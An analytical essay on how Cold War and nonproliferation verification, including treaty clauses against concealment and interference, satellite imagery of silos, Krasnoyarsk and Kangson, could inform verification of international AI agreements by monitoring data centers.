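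In 1969 the two governments began negotiating limits on nuclear weapons in the talks known as SALT I. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a State Department history, it took intensive research to find ways to check compliance without entering the other side's territory. On May 26, 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses against long-range missiles. The five-year Interim Agreement barred new fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and capped missile launchers on submarines.

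Both agreements rely on "national technical means of verification", a phrase that neither defines. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes these means as state-owned technologies for checking compliance from a distance, such as satellites and radar. The first few US-Soviet nuclear arms treaties had no other form of verification. The vague phrase was convenient for the United States, which did not publicly admit until 1978 that it photographed other countries from space. The physicists Garwin and Sagdeev say the ABM Treaty set the precedent for openly accepting such methods and banning interference with them.

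### The treaty wording

Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) and Article V of the *Interim Agreement on Strategic Offensive Arms* (1972) have the same four-part text, apart from the name of the agreement.

Each party must use its national technical means "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". In practice, this means that satellites may pass freely over another state's territory but spy planes may not, because a state controls its airspace but not the space above it.

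Each party also promises not to interfere with the other's technical means, provided those means operate lawfully. The texts don't define interference, but shooting down a satellite or blinding its camera with a laser would clearly count. In 1975 American officials investigated possible "blinding" of their satellites and concluded that the cause was several large fires along broken Soviet gas pipelines. The promise prohibits using anti-satellite weapons against these satellites, but not developing such weapons.

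Each agreement's ban on concealment applies only to "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" of that agreement. A state could therefore hide a tank factory without violating either one, since neither limited tanks.

Finally, the ban does not require either party to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". Both countries built submarines under cover, and this exception let them continue. It made the American delegation uneasy, and six days before the signing, the delegation's head, Gerard Smith, stated that the United States attached particular importance to applying Article V to submarines in port or being fitted out. The Soviets had not agreed to this. Robert Buchheim, who later represented the United States in compliance talks, told the U.S. Senate in 1979 that such one-sided statements did not legally bind the Soviets.

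The exception mattered in early 1975, when the United States complained that the Soviets were covering hull sections of missile submarines during construction. According to a Pentagon paper attached to a White House memo, *SALT Compliance* (Connor, 1976), the Soviets replied that this followed their past practice and that American shipyards also used covers extensively.

The two sides argued such points in the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum that the ABM Treaty created and that met in Geneva at least twice a year. Buchheim estimated that time spent on compliance was split about evenly between complaints about each side, because the Soviets insisted on balance.

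### Shelters over the Minuteman silos

The longest argument over concealment was about the temporary shelters that the US Air Force put over its underground Minuteman ICBM silos to keep out the weather during building work. From 1962 to 1972 these shelters covered 300 or 700 square feet (28 or 65 square meters). In 1973 the Air Force began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet (250 square meters) while it strengthened the silos. Between four and twelve were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks.

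The Soviets objected in 1973 that this was deliberate concealment. Concealment mattered because the two sides had agreed not to enlarge their silos by more than 10 to 15 percent, and a satellite can't measure a silo through a roof. The Americans replied that the shelters were only protection from the weather. That was probably true, and the Air Force had used shelters for a decade before the agreement. But the new shelters were nearly four times as large as the biggest old ones, so calling them "current practice" was a weak defense.

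In early 1977 the United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half. The Soviets still objected, and in late 1978 they added that the shelters made it harder to tell silos for single-warhead missiles from those for multiple-warhead missiles. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, six years after the first complaint, according to a State Department report in the same U.S. Senate record.

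The Americans made a similar complaint in 1977, when the Soviets stretched a large net over a test silo they were converting. The Soviets argued that the Interim Agreement didn't apply to this work, but later removed the net.

The two governments settled the matter with a more specific rule in SALT II, the follow-on treaty they signed in June 1979. They agreed not to cover ICBM silos with shelters that impede verification by national technical means, so neither side had to prove why the other had put up a shelter.

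### Coded signals and open roofs

SALT II also dealt with telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. Each side recorded the other's telemetry to learn about its missiles, and the Soviets had begun to encrypt some of their signals. The treaty banned the deliberate denial of telemetry "whenever such denial impedes verification", but otherwise allowed encryption.

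This rule was hard to enforce. To show that encryption impeded verification, the Americans would have had to explain which signals they needed, which would have revealed what they could intercept and how they used it. The Senate never approved SALT II, though both sides said they would observe its limits, and in the 1980s the United States accused the Soviets of breaking the telemetry rule. The 1991 START treaty replaced that rule with a near-total ban on encryption and a requirement to exchange recordings of the tests.

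The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty went further and required the parties to help each other's satellites. It eliminated land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, including the Soviet SS-20. The Soviets could keep the SS-25, a longer-range missile that also traveled by road and stayed in garages with sliding roofs. The Americans therefore worried that a garage might hold a banned SS-20.

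Under Article XII of the INF Treaty, either party could name a base for such permitted missiles up to six times a year. Within six hours, the other party had to open the roofs of all the launcher garages there, move the launchers outside uncovered, and leave them in view until twelve hours after the request. This duty lasted at most three years. The treaty's concealment ban also exempted covers used in deployment areas for normal training, maintenance and operations, including weather shelters.

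### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In mid-1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inland could help guide a nationwide missile defense. The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 750 km from the nearest border and faced northeast across about 4,000 km of Soviet land.

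The images were good evidence of the radar's location and direction. A phased-array radar steers its beam electronically, so its antenna is a fixed face of the building, and an image of the building shows which way it points. But location and direction mattered only if the radar was for early warning. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space, and the treaty allowed large phased-array radars for that purpose, as a Department of State analysis explains. The Americans' own radar on Shemya Island in Alaska tracked space objects, gave early warning and monitored Soviet missile tests, but it was at the edge of American territory.

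The Soviet explanation was weak. The radar closely resembled known Soviet early-warning radars, was badly placed for tracking satellites, and filled a gap in the country's warning coverage to the northeast. The Reagan administration called the radar "almost certainly" a violation in January 1984 and dropped "almost certainly" a year later. The Consultative Commission was the natural place to resolve the dispute, but Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes how the administration played down the commission's role between 1981 and 1985.

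In September 1987 the Soviets let three members of Congress and several specialists walk through the unfinished buildings. The visitors doubted that the radar could direct a missile defense but could not settle the legal question. The Soviets halted construction the next month. For two more years they tried to trade the radar's removal for changes to American radars in Greenland and England, which they considered violations too. In September 1989 they agreed to dismantle it without conditions, and on October 23 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet legislature that the radar had been a clear violation.

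Soviet officials later said the site was chosen to save money. To cover the same gap lawfully, the Soviets would have had to build on frozen ground in the remote northeast. If cost was the reason, the Americans were right that the installation was an illegal early-warning radar, but those who saw it as the start of a nationwide defense were probably wrong.

Like Al Kibar and Fordow, Krasnoyarsk can't show how often concealment succeeds. Everard quotes the analyst Amrom Katz: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden".

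### Soviet biological weapons

The ABM Treaty's rule on radars at least depended on features visible in photographs. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no such rule and no inspection system. It banned the development and production of biological weapons but allowed work with the same microbes for vaccines and other peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons program, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organization.

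American analysts had satellite images of several suspicious Soviet sites, with tight security and unusual storage buildings. But the tanks used to grow anthrax bacteria for weapons can also grow them for vaccines, and the tanks are indoors, where satellites can't see them. In 1979, anthrax from a military compound in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The Soviets blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons program became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

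The size and cooling equipment of a large AI data center are as visible as the radar, but what its chips are doing is as hard to see as the contents of a fermenter.

### What protection satellites still have

The American-Russian treaties that protected satellites have all ended. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, also banned interference and concealment, but it expired on February 5, 2026.

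Satellites still have some weaker legal protection. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires a state to consult others before any space activity that could harmfully interfere with theirs, and the United Nations Charter's general ban on force arguably covers an attack on a satellite. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has its own rule against interference, but it has never entered into force. None of these treaties prohibits a state from covering a data center.

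China was never a party to the bilateral treaties, so an AI agreement between the United States and China could not simply extend an existing promise not to interfere with satellites. The two countries also have no equivalent of the Consultative Commission's years of experience with disputes over roofs and nets.

### What AI proposals ask of satellites

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include satellite surveillance, mainly to find hidden chips. They argue that if an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only at the start, because no new ones could reach a secret site afterward. That depends on nearly perfect tracking, and the initial search could be large. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate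 that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Akash Wasil and colleagues, counts remote sensing among the methods a state can use without anyone's permission. It recommends commitments like those in START to prevent interference and help the parties exchange data.

Scher and Thiergart give satellites a smaller role. In their plan, states declare their chips, and inspectors count them and install cameras to make sure none leave. They note that much of the more advanced verification technology needs years of development, but physical access can often substitute for it.

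The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed of these plans. It would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. Within 120 days, every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared, monitored site. An appendix rates how useful each method would be for finding clusters of different sizes and gives the time that each cluster would need to reach the training limit:

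| H100-equivalents | Time to reach the limit | Usefulness of satellites and aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Not rated as useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Not rated as useful |

A cluster of 10,000 chips could therefore break the limit in little more than a day, so satellites would have to find the site before the training started. That is realistic for a new campus, which takes many months to build, but much less so for chips that a government moves into an existing building. The draft calls satellite and aerial surveillance "continuous", which is too generous given cloud cover and the gaps between satellite passes. The "somewhat useful" rating for 1,000 chips also seems optimistic, because a site that size can have the same cooling equipment as a hotel.

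Article X of the draft copies the ABM Treaty's promises on interference and deliberate concealment, but omits the exception for current construction practices. It also defines national technical means more broadly, to include aerial and cyber capabilities. The draft still requires each party to respect international law, so the broader definition would not permit spy flights over another country. States disagree about how much cyber spying international law allows.

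A suspicious image could lead to a challenge inspection, in which inspectors must get access within 24 hours. But the draft requires consensus in an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft models these inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the Convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The draft would also require a party to answer another's questions within five days, much as the American and Soviet governments had to answer each other's questions about nets and shelters.

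### Applying the old clauses to data centers

The promise not to interfere would be the easiest to reuse in an AI agreement, because it protects satellites regardless of what they photograph. The 1972 texts cover each party's own means of verification, but governments now buy many of their images from companies. The new agreement would also need to state whether the promise covers those companies' satellites.

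A ban on concealing cooling equipment is harder to write. Data centers have roofs to keep out the rain, and an owner may screen the chillers to reduce noise or satisfy a local planning board. An exception for practices that were common when the agreement began would protect these covers, as well as Amazon's design without visible fans and China's indoor substations. Without the exception, any of these could lead to an accusation, and the owner's government would have to show that the concealment was not deliberate.

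The Minuteman dispute suggests a way to avoid the question of motive. An agreement could ban new covers over cooling equipment at any site above a certain size, whatever their purpose, and require owners to declare existing covered sites for inspection. Noise barriers could remain if they were open at the top.

Such a ban would help only if the agreement limited or recorded something that cooling equipment reveals. The register in the draft by Scher and colleagues lists the location, type, number and connections of the chips, but not the site's power or cooling capacity. If it did, analysts could check both figures against satellite images. Twice the declared cooling would then be a discrepancy even if nobody knew what was inside the site, much as the Krasnoyarsk radar's position was suspicious before anyone had settled its purpose.

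Data centers couldn't directly copy the INF Treaty's practice of opening roofs for satellites. A crew can drive a missile launcher out of a garage in minutes, but can't practically move thousands of liquid-cooled racks outdoors. An owner could instead open the screens around a cooling yard on request, or shut down a declared-idle building during a thermal satellite's pass. Removed equipment would be easier to display. Under START, the United States cut up B-52 bombers and left the pieces in the Arizona desert for Russian satellites to photograph. A state that closed a data center could do the same with its chillers and transformers, but inspectors would still need to confirm that the chips had been destroyed.

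Private ownership adds a legal problem. The US Air Force owned the Minuteman shelters and could stop using them when the president decided to. Most large data centers belong to companies, and a treaty binds only states, so each government would have to pass laws on how owners may cover their equipment. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also applies to private industry, as a precedent. The United States passed a law in 1998 to make its companies comply with it. A similar law for data centers would have to cover landlords, cloud companies and their tenants, and would probably need to override local rules that require the screens.

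## Private satellite analysis of nuclear programs

The American and Soviet governments photographed each other's weapons sites and argued about the results in private. Outsiders had to trust their conclusions because no company sold images sharp enough to check them. That changed in 1999 with the launch of Ikonos, the first commercial satellite with 1 m pixels. Early the next year, the Federation of American Scientists published Ikonos images of a North Korean missile launch site, and private groups have done similar work since.

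Four American organizations do much of the private satellite analysis of nuclear programs. The physicist David Albright founded the Institute for Science and International Security in 1993. Jeffrey Lewis leads a team at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, part of the Middlebury Institute in California. 38 North, a program of the Stimson Center in Washington, covers only North Korea. The Federation of American Scientists tracks the world's nuclear arsenals and has since applied the same skills to data centers.

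### Natanz and Arak

On August 14, 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced in Washington that Iran was building two secret nuclear sites. Its *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002) places one at Natanz, about 100 miles north of Isfahan, and the other at Arak. Albright's institute used this information to find both sites and buy satellite images of them, which CNN reported on December 12.

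The opposition group had said that Natanz was a plant for making reactor fuel. The Institute for Science and International Security thought this unlikely and suggested that it was a uranium enrichment plant, most likely using gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope used in bombs and reactors. The institute also identified Arak as a plant for heavy water, which one type of reactor needs. Both identifications were right. Albright and Hinderstein (2003) report in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* that Iran's president acknowledged the Natanz enrichment plant in February 2003 and that by March the IAEA had described its centrifuges as sophisticated.

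Arak is better evidence than Natanz of what satellite images can show. The Arms Control Association notes that the institute based its conclusion about Arak on the image, but for Natanz it also relied on unnamed "other sources." A heavy-water plant has distinctive tall towers, while a centrifuge hall can look like any large industrial building.

Publishing the images also made it easier for officials to talk. In August the State Department had declined to discuss the opposition group's claims because they involved intelligence. In December its spokesman said that Iran had been "caught" building a secret underground site, according to the Acronym Institute. The secrecy may not have violated Iran's agreement with the IAEA, which required it to open a new plant to inspectors only six months before nuclear material arrived. An AI agreement would need a much earlier deadline for declaring a data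 center if analysts were to treat undeclared construction as a breach.

### Three missile-silo fields

In 2021 private analysts found three fields of missile silos in the deserts of northern and western China without any public tip about where to look. They knew what to look for because China had already built a few silos under large inflatable domes at a training area near Jilantai. Decker Eveleth, a researcher working with Lewis's team, searched Planet's images for similar domes and found a regular grid of them near Yumen. The Federation and a US Air Force research institute then found the other two fields.

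| Field | Who found it | Made public (2021) | First count | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | James Martin Center | June 30 | 119 | 120 |
| Hami | Federation of American Scientists | July 26 | 110 | 110 |
| Ordos (Hanggin Banner) | China Aerospace Studies Institute | August 12 | About 40 | About 90 |

Construction at Yumen began in March 2020, according to Kristensen and Korda (2021), so a building site of about 800 square kilometers went unreported for 15 months. Once analysts knew the pattern, they found Hami about five months after construction began. The first count of silos at Ordos was much too low, probably because builders had not yet started many of them.

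The Chinese newspaper Global Times reported a suggestion that the sites were wind turbine foundations, according to Arise News' *China building second nuclear missiles base, analysts say*, but this was unlikely. The fields had one dome for roughly every 7 square kilometers, far more space than turbines need, and a turbine foundation doesn't need a dome with an airlock. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction* describes a radar image of one dome at Yumen that showed the airlock's frame and activity at the center, where a silo would be. The radar could not clearly show the silo itself.

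The Pentagon soon appeared to agree that the sites were silos. In 2023 its annual report on China's military said that the three fields had at least 300 silos and that some held missiles. The private analysts were right about the construction, but they could not tell how many silos China would fill. Defense News' *US military warns China is building more nuclear missile silos* pointed out that some might have been decoys. Analysts of data-center construction face the same problem, because a finished data hall may not contain chips.

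### The argument over Kangson

Analysts spent years disputing whether a building at Kangson, near Pyongyang, was a secret enrichment plant. According to *Revisiting Kangsong* (Albright, 2018), the first information came from a defector who had worked nearby. South Korea passed this information to allied governments by about 2016. Albright made it public in May 2018 without knowing the building's exact location.

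Lewis's team had found a possible building by July. Kangson was an old name for the town of Chollima, so the team compared the factories around the town with propaganda footage of visits by North Korea's leaders. Only one large site never appeared in the footage. It had a security wall about 1 km long and a main hall of 50 by 110 m. In eight winter images, the hall's roof was bare while nearby roofs had snow, which suggested something inside was producing heat.

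The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) called the site an enrichment plant and cited a US government source. Lewis was more cautious and told the magazine that his team could not say whether the site was an enrichment plant. Albright still thought the team had overrated its ability to identify a centrifuge plant, but he noted that the construction dates fitted a peak in North Korea's purchases of centrifuge parts in 2002 and 2003.

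Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, made the most detailed case against identifying Kangson as an enrichment plant in 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020). The building's windows suggested two floors, and centrifuges normally stand on concrete pads that are too heavy for an upper floor. He saw no air-conditioning units like those at the known plant in Yongbyon. He also expected an enrichment plant to have 40 to 60 deliveries or removals of uranium-gas cylinders a year, but a UN panel had reported that governments watching the site had seen none. Heinonen concluded that Kangson probably made centrifuge parts, though he thought only an inspection could settle the question.

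Commercial images could easily have missed the cylinders. If each of 50 cylinders a year was in view for one hour at a random time, an analyst with one image a week would have about a 1 in 4 chance of seeing even one. Heinonen recognized this weakness but expected governments to have watched more closely.

In September 2024 North Korea published photographs of its leader, Kim Jong Un, walking among centrifuges at an unnamed plant. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and the news service NK Pro matched them to Kangson the same day, according to the center's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024). They based the match partly on floor space that North Korea had added that year. Heinonen still doubted that the added space was for centrifuges, because images taken during construction showed partitions better suited to offices and workshops,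 as Radio Free Asia's *Satellite photos show expansion of suspected North Korean uranium enrichment site* reports.

The IAEA became more confident in steps. In August 2018 it described the site as "not inconsistent" with an enrichment plant, which Albright considered a weak endorsement. Six years later, a few weeks before the photographs appeared, the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) said only that the complex shared features with the Yongbyon plant. In November 2024 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, found the photographs consistent with Kangson's main building and its annex, and referred to an "undeclared enrichment facility at Kangson". In August 2026 the agency reported signs that the annex had been operating since January, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026).

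No inspector has been inside, so the IAEA's conclusion still depends partly on photographs that North Korea chose to release. But the evidence is strong, because the photographs show centrifuges in rooms that match the building seen from above. Heinonen's argument about the floors also looks weaker now that photographs from a newer plant at Yongbyon show centrifuges on both floors.

Analysts were better at identifying Kangson than at estimating its size. Heinonen calculated from the hall's floor area that it could hold 5,000 to 6,000 centrifuges. Albright suggested a design capacity of 6,000 to 12,000, in line with the parts North Korea had bought. Arms Control Wonk's *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon* estimates that the hall probably has 3,936. If that is right, Heinonen's estimate was 27 to 52 percent too high, and the top of Albright's purchase-based range was about three times the actual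 number. Analysts of AI data centers can make the same errors when they infer the number of racks from floor space or assign a company's chips to one of its buildings.

38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) reports that both the IAEA and outside analysts thought a new building at Yongbyon was for enrichment because it resembled Kangson. Kim visited an enrichment plant a year later, and the IAEA matched the photographs to the building. This is a better test of image analysis than Kangson, because analysts published their conclusion before seeing the interior.

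### Three thousand warheads

A 2011 Georgetown University study shows how analysts can go wrong by inferring too much from what they can see. Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official, and his students spent three years collecting material on the tunnels that China's missile force had dug to protect its weapons. Chinese state media had put the tunnels' length at about 5,000 km. The students used satellite images, military publications, blogs and a television drama about the missile force. Their study suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, when most outside estimates were a few hundred.

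The tunnels were real, but their length is weak evidence of the number of warheads. A country with few missiles may dig many tunnels so that an enemy doesn't know where the missiles are. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists traced the figure of 3,000 warheads to internet posts that all repeated a single 1995 essay, which had no reliable source.

China's plutonium supply also made the figure of 3,000 warheads implausible. Outside experts estimated that China had produced about 2 tonnes of plutonium for weapons. At 4 kg per warhead, 3,000 warheads would need 12 tonnes. Karber said that he did not know how many warheads China had and wanted to challenge the accepted estimates. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that China had warheads in the low 200s. Dividing a data center's power supply by its estimated number of chips is a similar check, and it can expose an absurd claim even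 when nobody can see inside the building.

### How the IAEA uses commercial images

The IAEA buys commercial images too. It has had no inspectors in North Korea since April 2009 and pays for its images of the country with voluntary contributions from member states. It combines the images with other information and warns that it can't confirm what a building is for without access.

The agency has monitored North Korea's reactors by looking for water and steam. From October 2023 it saw a strong flow of water from the cooling system of a new reactor at Yongbyon. During a cold spell in December, the flow melted river ice and gave off steam, which showed that the water was warm, and the agency concluded that the reactor had started up. At an older reactor nearby, it noted 11 shutdowns of only a few days each in about a year. Detecting such short shutdowns requires frequent images. Analysts could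 use the same signs to monitor a data center that discharges its cooling water into a river.

The IAEA also used commercial images when Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. According to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had stopped work for safety reasons, so Grossi relied on the images to brief the agency's board and the UN Security Council on the damage.

Private analysts sometimes publish before the IAEA does. Zwirko (2026) writes in *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* that NK Pro reported an expansion of the older Yongbyon enrichment plant in September 2026, and that Grossi described it to the IAEA board in November. The two findings agree, but if both came from similar satellite images, they are not independent proof of what the building does.

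### Tips and second opinions

Analysts found Natanz, Arak, Kangson, Al Kibar and Fordow after tips. They found the silo fields without tips because the fields were huge, stood in open desert and repeated a known design. A large new AI campus has much in common with the silo fields. A small data center in an old factory is more like Kangson, and analysts would probably need a name or an address before they could find it.

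Rival teams improved the work on Kangson, though their exchanges were sometimes sharp. Lewis's team put its historical images online, so Heinonen and others could examine the same building and argue about its windows. Nobody could have done that with Albright's first report, which gave no location. The rivals also helped by stating their doubts, although The Diplomat's headline did not convey Lewis's caution.

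Rivals can't check data-center estimates as easily when companies such as SemiAnalysis and SynMax sell the details to clients. Still, different teams counted different numbers of buildings at Shackelford, a modest example of what several teams can reveal by looking at one site.

### What carries over to data centers

Data centers greatly outnumber major nuclear plants. The IAEA counted 415 operating power reactors in 31 countries in late 2024, while SemiAnalysis follows more than 5,000 data centers. No team could know every data center as well as a small team can know every large building at Yongbyon.

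Nuclear analysts also start with better official lists than data-center analysts do. IAEA safeguards agreements require 191 states to declare their nuclear material and the plants that handle it, so an undeclared plant can stand out as a discrepancy. The Federation of American Scientists notes that there is no comprehensive public database of data centers, so finding an unlisted one tells analysts little.

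Large AI data centers are easier to recognize than centrifuge plants, partly because their cooling equipment is visible from above. The hall at Kangson, in North Korea, had no obvious cooling equipment. But it is harder to establish what a data center is used for. Even a photograph of the racks, like those North Korea released of its centrifuges, would not show what the chips were computing.

Other records can narrow the possibilities, but their availability varies by country. For North Korea, analysts had to rely on defectors, propaganda and purchases of parts. Permits and company filings are plentiful for American data centers but much scarcer for Chinese ones, so a disagreement like the one over Huawei's campus at Horinger could last as long as the one over Kangson. Records of chip sales could help analysts as purchases of centrifuge parts did for North Korea.

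### Whether to publish the location

Albright published his Kangson report despite resistance from governments because he feared that someone would otherwise leak the story without its uncertainties. A June 2018 newspaper report supported his concern. It described the plant as underground, although an image taken during construction suggested that the main hall had no underground level. Publication doesn't seem to have driven North Korea to hide the site, since the country later enlarged the building where satellites could see it and publicly displayed the centrifuges.

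Publishing the location of most commercial data centers adds little risk, because it is already available from companies, permits or maps. The Federation's data-center study gives coordinates for its example sites to a hundredth of an arcsecond, or about 30 cm. Labeling equipment is a more serious concern, because a map that identifies a campus's only substation helps an analyst estimate its power but could also help a saboteur shut the site down. Analysts could publish the equipment count and power estimate without marking every transformer.

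Analysts who find a suspected violation of an AI agreement would do better to give the location to inspectors first and publish it after the visit. The owner of a secret data center could remove its chips in days and leave inspectors with an empty building, whereas Iran could not move the halls at Natanz in the six months between the opposition group's announcement and the IAEA's first visit.
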